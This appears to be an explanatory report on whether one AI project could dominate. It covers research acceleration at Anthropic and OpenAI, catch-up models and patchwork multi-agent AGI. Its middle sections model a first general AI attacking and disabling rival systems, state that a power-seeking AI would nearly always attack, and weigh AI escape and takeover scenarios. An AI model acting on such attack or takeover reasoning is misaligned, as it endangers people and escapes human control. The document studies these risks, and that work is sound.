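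Secrecy can still help the leader if ideas leak at the same speed as before. Suppose each private idea leaks after six months. A project that discovers 100 ideas a year has about 50 private ones at any time, and a project that discovers 1,000 has about 500. Kokotajlo accepted a version of this argument and thought it "probably" made dominance by one project more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

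### What a better research AI is worth

The leader's researchers may have an unreleased AI that their competitors can't use. How much this helps depends on what else research requires. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the assumption that AI has doubled a company's overall progress and works out how much help the researchers must be getting:

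1. Overall progress comes from more computing power for training and from better software. If only software speeds up, it has to improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. Software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
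3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after some months the researchers need still more help, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of such speed-ups. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

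Her model also gives a rough estimate of the leader's advantage. Suppose AI makes the leader's labour ten times as productive and the follower's five times, and the two have equal computing power. The leader's software then improves √2, or about 1.4, times as fast as the follower's. If software accounts for half of the follower's progress, the leader's overall progress is about 21% faster. By the earlier formula, that supports a lead of only about three and a half months if the follower's pace doubles every year, even though the leader's research AI is twice as good.

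More computing power could give the leader a bigger margin. If AI did all the research, computing power would determine both how many experiments a company could run and how many AI researchers it had, so doubling it would double the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* expects current trends to lead to AI that can design its own successor "given enough compute". 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026) summarises the report's most extreme scenario as one in which computing power alone sets the speed of research. That would hurt Chinese developers, who have far less computing power, but would matter less among the three American leaders. A company could also use its lead to increase sales and spend the revenue on chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

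Bottlenecks reduce all of these advantages. If engineers spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up and they can't skip, even instant coding would only double their code output. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, so its bottleneck is weaker than that, unless much of the extra code is worth little. METR's Thomas Kwa infers from the eightfold figure that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' productivity, though some of his colleagues disagree.

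Judgement may be a harder bottleneck to remove. A company that can try a thousand ideas still has to judge which are worth an expensive training run. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI research keeps accelerating only if discoveries don't get harder too quickly. In the square-root model with a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the amount of AI labour and makes research 1.4 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, it will arrive sooner and progress will accelerate. If it takes 1.6 times as much, progress will slow down. A follower on the same path stays the same number of months behind in both cases, but the difference in ability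 between the two projects grows when progress accelerates and shrinks when it slows.

Researchers don't agree on which case is more likely. In February, Kwa's simple model, summarised in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032. In November, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### Anthropic's faster year

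Cotra made her estimate after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

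The main published measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

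These results surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on progress it expected rather than progress it had observed.

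Outsiders can't check the central finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the hoarding in Kokotajlo's model. The redaction suggests that Anthropic believes it has methods its competitors lack, but outsiders can't tell from it how many there are or how long they will stay private.

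The public data also have another plausible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace only once, and Anthropic may have been later to train reasoning on a large scale. METR had evidence for its explanation that nostalgebraist couldn't see, and it accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why the faster pace has continued.

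The size of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, modeled a jump at Mythos followed by faster progress, and found that a pace 1.63 times the old one fit the data well.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

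OpenAI's evidence, published in November, concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The model assigns a probability *p* to each token that comes next in the text, and the loss is the average of −log *p*. Perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens.

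OpenAI measured 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of the models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

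The sevenfold increase looks large partly because the earlier rate was very low. There was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but OpenAI was improving its models in other ways during that time. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

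gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. On this view, the sudden fall in loss shows a company clearing a backlog, and AI need not have had much to do with it.

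The fall in loss has not produced a matching break in OpenAI's capability scores. Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the sevenfold figure is a poor measure of how much faster OpenAI is moving towards general AI.

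Anthropic has since published its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that loss falls over time at both companies. But loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so the two curves can't show which company is ahead.

### Pulling away or speeding up together

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called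 recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. He gave no measurement to compare with the October report. The situation may have changed in the intervening weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely to mean any AI help with building the next model.

So far, the evidence doesn't show one project increasing its lead. When METR included every developer's models, it found that the pace of progress had risen to 1.4 times the earlier rate. Anthropic, whose acceleration is the best documented, sped up by more than that. This might mean Anthropic is gaining on the rest, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

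In November, Anthropic led the public index by five points. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. If the two indexes use similar units, a competitor improving at the new pace would cover five points in about nine weeks, and one at the old pace would take about four months. OpenAI's faster progress in 2024 put it at the frontier for a while, but Anthropic caught up after its own pace increased.

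There is also no good evidence that AI is accelerating all three companies together. Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up by October, and OpenAI sped up most clearly on one measure, but its capability scores don't show a matching acceleration. The evidence best supports the view that the companies have sped up at different times, and that AI is probably responsible for much of Anthropic's current pace. To see whether one project was extending its lead, an evaluator would have to compare unreleased models from several companies over several generations, but METR has published a detailed study of this kind of acceleration at only one company.

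The companies may also agree to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Followers could then catch up with a leader that had stopped at the limit. But Anthropic warned in response that companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the pause to find better ways to train models. After the pause, a leader could be level with its competitors on the agreed measures but have more private ideas.

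## Would the first project to arrive stay the only one?

A second project might reach general AI only weeks after the first. To remain the only one for longer, the first project would have to stop its competitors, merge with them or hope that they give up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not use that time to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. A project could also dominate without being the only one, if it grew so much faster than its competitors that they no longer mattered.

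### Attack, defence and lag

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled what happens if the first general AI tries to disable the second. Their lag–attack–defence model uses four periods of time:

- *L*, the lag, is how long after the first system the second one comes into existence.
- *T*, the takeoff time, is how long each system then needs before it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. Bostrom's takeoff is different, because it ends at superintelligence.
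- *A* is the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- *D* is the time it takes to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack permanently disables a competitor that hasn't finished its defence, and fails against one that has. Counting from the day the first system comes into existence, its attack is ready after *T* + *A*. The second system starts *L* later, so its defence is ready after *L* + *T* + *D*. The first system therefore prevails if

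*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or *A* < *L* + *D*.

Both systems have to go through takeoff, so the time it takes gives neither an advantage. The attacker is still favoured because the defender has to make up for its late start as well as prepare its defence. Even a system created on the same day as the first would lose if attacking were quicker than defending.

At one threshold on Epoch AI's index, Google DeepMind was 14 days behind the leaders and Moonshot was 161 days behind. If general AI arrived with the same gaps, and the first project immediately began an attack on its rivals that took a month, Google would have its own system about two weeks before the attack was finished. If a defence took three days, the attack on Google would fail. It would succeed against Moonshot, which would still be months from having its own system.

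Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as a normally distributed random variable. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each period in the two cases they work through. The numbers are easiest to read as days.

| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability that the first system prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | About 1 |
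| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

The first system prevails if its margin, *L* + *D* − *A*, is above zero. In the first case the average margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days. If the three periods are independent, their variances add up, so the margin's standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. Zero is 17 standard deviations below the average, so the first system is practically certain to prevail. In the second case the average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. For the first system to prevail, the margin would have to be more than 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

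These extreme results depend on very small uncertainties. Nobody could estimate to within three days how long an AI would need to plan an unprecedented attack. If all the standard deviations in the second case were three times as large, the probability would rise from 0.3% to about 18%.

Judging which period is longest is easier. The first system prevails whenever either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might give those possibilities a combined probability of 92%. In the other 8% of cases the attack takes longest, though the first system could still prevail in some of them.

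Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks will be quicker than defences, at least at first, because of how computer security works. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have time to find one. The defender will almost certainly fix a different flaw from the one the attacker found. But a defender with the resources to find 95 of the flaws will stop most attackers who know of only one, so heavy spending may favour defence.

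Bostrom thought the shape of takeoff did matter. In one of his examples, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead would be superintelligent three months before its competitor's system did most of the work of improving itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves out this advantage, because it considers only whether an attack comes in time, not how capable the attacker is. They accept that takeoff would matter if a more capable attacker had a better chance of winning, which seems the more realistic assumption. It would also matter if the two systems went through takeoff at different speeds, because a second system that needed a month less would in effect be a month less behind.

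### Whether the first system would attack

In the simple model, the first system knows it is first. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so neither a system nor its developer could be sure of that. Suppose a system knows that it and its competitor started six months apart, but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Suppose also that an attack takes two months to prepare and a defence takes one. If the system is ahead, its attack succeeds, because it is ready after two months and the competitor's defence can't be ready until the seventh. If it is behind, its attack comes eight months after the competitor started, when the competitor's defence is already in place. Attacking therefore has at best an even chance of success, and the competitor may attack first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that this kind of uncertainty makes defending more attractive.

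They also define AGI as a system that seeks power strategically, which most definitions don't require. A general AI that did what its developers wanted would attack only if they wanted it to. Whoever makes the decision, the choice depends on what each result is worth. Let *V* be the value of a successful attack, *F* the value of a failed one and *N* the value of not attacking. If the chance of success is *p*, attacking is better when

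*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

If *V* is 100, *N* is 60 and *F* is 0, the attacker needs a better than 60% chance of success. If a failed attack is no worse than doing nothing, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that a power-seeking system would nearly always attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty. A company would face such a penalty, because its executives could go to prison and its government could seize its computers. It would therefore need much more confidence than an AI that would lose nothing by failing.

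The model leaves out bargaining too. The second system could offer concessions in return for peace, but the first could take them and still attack later, when it would probably be stronger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the first system might keep a bargain if it expected profitable trade.

Several competitors would make it much harder for the first system to stay the only one, because it would have to defeat all of them. If it had a 90% chance against each of five, and the results were independent, its chance of defeating all five would be 59%. It would also have to divide its resources, which would slow every attack, and the competitors would have a good reason to join forces.

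### A lead that feeds itself

An early lead could also become permanent without any attack. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies, each a country or an alliance. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps widening by itself and nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance.

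The simplest version assumes plenty of hardware. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once any initial head start is over, they change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *βz* − *ax*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *bz*.

Wider use improves the leader's AI by supplying data and experience (with strength *β*), and better AI encourages wider use (with strength *ρ*). Copying closes the gap in quality at rate *a*, and the gap in use closes at rate *b* as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower catches up. The lead widens if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years without the other's effect on it, and *ab* is 0.04. The lead then fades if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, since *βρ* is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, since *βρ* is 0.09.

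With recursive self-improvement, *a* would be negative because a lead in quality would produce a larger lead, and the gap would widen no matter how weak the other effects were. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, so the shortage may end up holding back only the follower.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about 21% of them the two economies converged, and in about 51% the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest the lead kept growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30% higher. A longer head start hardly changed how often the economies converged, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised their share from 46% to 62%.

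Most of the divergence came from the range of values Sytsma chose for the strength of self-reinforcing AI progress, so those percentages are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma picked values at random from a range in which five-eighths were positive, and a positive value practically guarantees a widening lead in this model. Self-reinforcing progress was present in 96% of the extreme cases. The condition for a widening lead is more informative than the percentages, but nobody has yet measured *β* or *ρ* for general AI.

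The simulations also tested whether a follower could recover after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The strongest measures, which restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and new infrastructure, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier generally worked better.

These results don't transfer easily to rival companies. Two companies in California buy the same chips, recruit the same researchers and sell to the same customers, so gaps between them should close faster than gaps between hostile economies. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that people can deploy it reliably. Even if the leading economy dominated, with a hundred times its rival's income, the rival might still have general AI of its own.

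### Invention and adoption

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that being first to invent something is "overrated as a source of competitive advantage". They think secrets won't last, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies. They expect advantage to depend much more on how well companies and governments use AI. They see America's real advantage over China in its use of cloud computing, its digitised businesses and its trained workforce. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy. If general AI does too, a lead of a few months will make little difference.

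The short gaps between the leading companies support the claim that inventors gain no lasting advantage. But in Sytsma's model, wide use of AI helps a lead grow, so a country that copied general AI and adopted it fastest could still end up dominant.

The best reply to the second half is that AI might do much of the work of adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire people to install them, secure them and teach the staff. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that general AI could do those jobs itself, and so "can orchestrate its own diffusion". He still expects adoption to take time, mainly because of regulation. His median estimate is ten years from AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that does half of them. But he expects it to take only four years from the same starting point to reach AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most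 fields, again as a median. If those estimates are right, much stronger systems would arrive while companies were still learning to use the first ones.

A project that uses its AI for research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages of computing power and slow data collection to limit how far AI can speed up its own development, though they say they could be wrong. They wrote before METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR estimated a doubling of pace. That is far less than the unlimited acceleration they were arguing against, but it came from work inside one company and did not depend on wide adoption.

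### Merger by government

Governments could also create a single project by merging several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to do this in the West. China would presumably keep its own projects, so the merged Western project would still have at least one Chinese competitor.

A merger could lengthen the West's lead by pooling computers. If three equal companies merged, the new project would have three times the computing power of each. That is worth about eight months if effective compute grows fivefold a year, the lower figure Davidson used (log 3 / log 5 = 0.68 years). The real gain would probably be smaller. Forethought warns that a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the West's models.

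Some people think a merger is inevitable, but Forethought doubts it, for these reasons:

- Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two projects can share it and both make a profit.
- A government that wants control for reasons of national security can hire several companies as contractors, as it does for weapons.
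- Regulators could stop a leader from pulling too far ahead. They could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At Davidson's growth rates, this would keep those competitors within 6 to 17 months of the leader.

In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 11% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. The forecast covers only mergers before the first AGI arrives. A government might be more willing to take over its country's projects once one of them had succeeded.

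### Which outcome would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powerful AI systems would be safer for people than one. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals match people's, then people have a 10% chance of a good future when a single system dominates. If there are a great many systems, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the systems might instead fight a long war in which people were the casualties.

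Their argument holds only if a friendly minority of systems is enough to protect people. If a single hostile system could cause a catastrophe, adding systems would add danger. For example, if each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that ten independent systems are all aligned is only 35%. Whether several systems are safer than one therefore depends a good deal on whether defence is easier than attack, and also on how independent the systems are. If developers train them all in much the same way, they may all have the same fault, and ten would protect people little better than one.

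People who prefer a unipolar outcome also worry about how competition affects developers and AI systems. Developers with a long lead can pause and work on safety, but those with a competitor two weeks behind may feel they can't. If many AI systems compete, those that put all their resources into their own growth could displace those that spend some on people.

Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A small group could use the project to seize permanent control, and no other Western company would have the expertise and the motive to expose them. Competing companies, by contrast, have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives everyone else access. Forethought is very unsure of its conclusion and thinks good rules for either arrangement matter more than the choice between them.

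### Published forecasts

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that most scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years lean towards a unipolar outcome, because either a government takes charge or one system escapes control. Forecasters are more divided, but they answered differently worded questions.

The most direct forecasting question is Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), which contrasts a singleton, a single power that controls the world, with "a multipolar world". In October 2024 the forecast was 50%, with a range of 17% to 74% and 54 forecasters. By November 2025 it had fallen to 33%, with 59 forecasters. With so few forecasters, a few of them changing their minds could account for much of the fall.

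A small play-money market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, stood at 64% in April 2025. Under its terms, the superintelligence only has to become "more powerful than any single government", which is much easier than controlling the world.

*outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, another LessWrong post, gives one person's estimates for countries. The author puts a two-thirds chance on the leading project trying for a unipolar outcome and a one-quarter chance on such an attempt avoiding an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future. Together these give about a 17% chance of a successful unipolar outcome. The other one-third goes to a multipolar outcome, with a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe, which gives 25%. The remaining 58% is catastrophe, which includes AI takeovers that leave a single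 AI in control. The total chance of one dominant power, human or AI, could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 75%, depending on how many of the catastrophes are takeovers of that kind.

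## Could a network of systems become general before any single system does?

Most arguments about which project will be first assume that the first general AI will be a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that general ability will instead appear first in a group of AI agents, none of which is general by itself. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call such a group a "patchwork AGI" and compare it to a research institute, which can solve problems that none of its staff could solve alone. If the agents belonged to different companies, general AI could arrive without any one project having built it.

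### How a patchwork would form

The hypothesis has four steps:

1. Agents have uneven skills. A model may answer doctoral-level science questions and still fail at something easy. Developers widen the differences when they give an agent a harness suited to one field, which can make it worse at other work.
2. Agents delegate. An agent that can't do part of a task passes it to one that can. Customers also have a reason to split up work that the best model could do alone, because a cheaper specialist is often good enough.
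3. Shared protocols let agents from different developers work together. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside data, in 2024. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with one another.
4. Transaction costs fall. These are the costs of finding another agent, connecting to it and checking its work.

The last step determines how fast the network grows. Suppose the best model does a job for $10 and a specialist does it for $4. If finding and checking the specialist costs $8, customers will use the best model, but if that cost falls to $1, the specialist saves them half the money. Tomašev and colleagues think that if these costs fell almost to zero, the network could become much more complex very quickly. A better orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, could also make a network of existing agents suddenly more capable.

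Their example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. Together they can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. To count as general, a network would have to do the same across a very wide range of tasks.

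### Services that build services

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each do a particular kind of task, such as translation. The collection would be general because one of its services would be developing new ones. Drexler said in a 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI".

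He also suggested a way to match tasks to services. A neural network can represent each task and each service as a list of numbers, so that similar ones are close together. A request to label objects in a street scene would go to the nearest service, perhaps one trained on photographs of cities. If no service was near enough, the request would go to a development service, which would build one. A network of services like this could have gaps and still be general, much as a person can be generally intelligent without having learned accounting.

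In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) accepted that services might replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. But he doubted that separate services could compete with a unified system for long, because many tasks are hard to divide. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that work. He also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them.

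Language models have mostly developed as Ngo expected. One model can now translate, write code and summarise documents using the same trained parameters. Companies sell these abilities as services, but the services are often the same model with different instructions.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell would not call a collection of specialists intelligent. They argue that intelligence means solving many problems with a few general ideas, and they contrast it with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human expertise. In one study he cites, surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator; only experience with that simulator did. If people with such narrow skills count as intelligent, he argues, a system made of millions of specialised modules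 should too. This dispute doesn't matter much for definitions of general AI based on what a system can do.

### A formal argument for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that systems of agents have an advantage over single models. They start from the "Average Trap", their term for the problem that a single model has to use one set of parameters for everything, and training chooses the set with the lowest average error. If the best parameters for law differ from the best ones for chess, a single model has to compromise, while two specialists can each use the best parameters for their own task.

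Their main result concerns how quickly errors shrink as training data increases. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *D* the number of dimensions of the whole problem, which is roughly how many separate features an answer can depend on. A single model's error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*D*). If *K* specialists divide the work and none faces more than *d* dimensions, their error is roughly proportional to *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). The ratio of the specialists' error to the single model's is therefore

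*K* × *N*^(1/*D* − 1/*d*).

Because *d* is smaller than *D*, the exponent is negative and the ratio falls as data increases. For example, suppose *D* is 20, *d* is 5 and *K* is 10. The specialists make about 26% more errors than the single model with a million examples, but fewer than half as many with a billion. Liao and colleagues extend the result to networks in which agents pass work to one another, and conclude that the network's error falls "exponentially faster". But the ratio in their formula falls only as a power of *N*. The amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy does grow exponentially, but with the number of dimensions.

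The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The world's tasks divide cleanly into separate problems, each with few dimensions.
- The system almost always sends a task to the right agent.
- The connections between agents don't magnify errors without limit.
- The single model makes no use of the way the tasks divide.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each input goes to only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues say that this design belongs to the same class as their simplest system of agents, so it should have the same advantage. But a mixture-of-experts model is still one model trained by one project. The mathematics gives a reason to divide the work, but it doesn't show that the work has to be divided between separate agents, let alone between companies.

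### Experiments with groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of single agents and groups, found mixed results. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of group. Single agents and groups had the same tools and the same limit on total steps. The table shows average success rates on five of the six tests, with the best kind of group for each test.

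| Test | Single agent | Best group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

The sixth test, of command-line tasks, also gave mixed results. Over all the tests and kinds of group, the average change was −0.3%.

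The agents' records help explain the differences. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary. In the financial test, agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. This resembles the example Tomašev and colleagues give and is the best experimental support for it. But every agent in a group used the same model and had the same tools, so the improvement came from working in parallel rather than from combining different skills.

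Groups also use more computing power, which can make cooperation look more useful than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computing power. In one study, a single model answered 67.0% of questions correctly, and five agents that debated their answers got 71.5%. But taking the five agents' most common answer before the debate gave 74.7%, so debating made the result worse. Across the nine studies, groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times.

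*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with groups given the same number of reasoning tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, debating agents 38.0%, and groups that divided the question into parallel parts 34.2%. Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, which implies that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender started with. A single agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly therefore can't do worse than one that sees only messages. Real models use long documents imperfectly, so a group may still win when there is too much material for one agent to handle well.

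Agents gain more from cooperating when they know different things. Suppose three agents each see one tossed coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. One or two of them could only guess, but all three can always answer correctly by pooling what they saw. A network of companies with private data might have a similar advantage. The agents still have to share what they know, though, and in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents that each held part of the evidence did worse than random guessing after a debate.

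Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of sharing lowers performance in *The Collaboration Tax*. They chose 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve, then gave each of two agents half the information. Of the 11 models tested, the weakest lost about half their success rate when they had to cooperate, and more capable models lost less. Failed pairs often made up facts, didn't ask each other for missing information, or accepted an answer without checking it. Warning the agents against these mistakes removed a substantial part of the loss, so some of it is easy to avoid.

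Together, these results suggest that a network might have only a short time in which it could become general before any single system does. Weak models cooperate badly. Strong models need less help, and Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. By the time models cooperate well enough to form a general network, the best of them may be close to general on their own. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, treats large groups of agents as a route from general AI to superintelligence, which means they would contribute mainly after general AI exists.

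None of the experiments tests the hypothesis directly, because none connects specialised agents from many companies and measures the full range of what they can do. In principle a network should never be less capable than its best member, since it could always give that member the whole task. How much sooner the network could become general than any one member depends on how different their weaknesses are. If they all shared GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories, for example, combining them would not help.

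### Who would get the credit

If all the agents were copies of one company's model, that company would have built the first general AI, at least by the standards of researchers who test a model together with its tools and harness.

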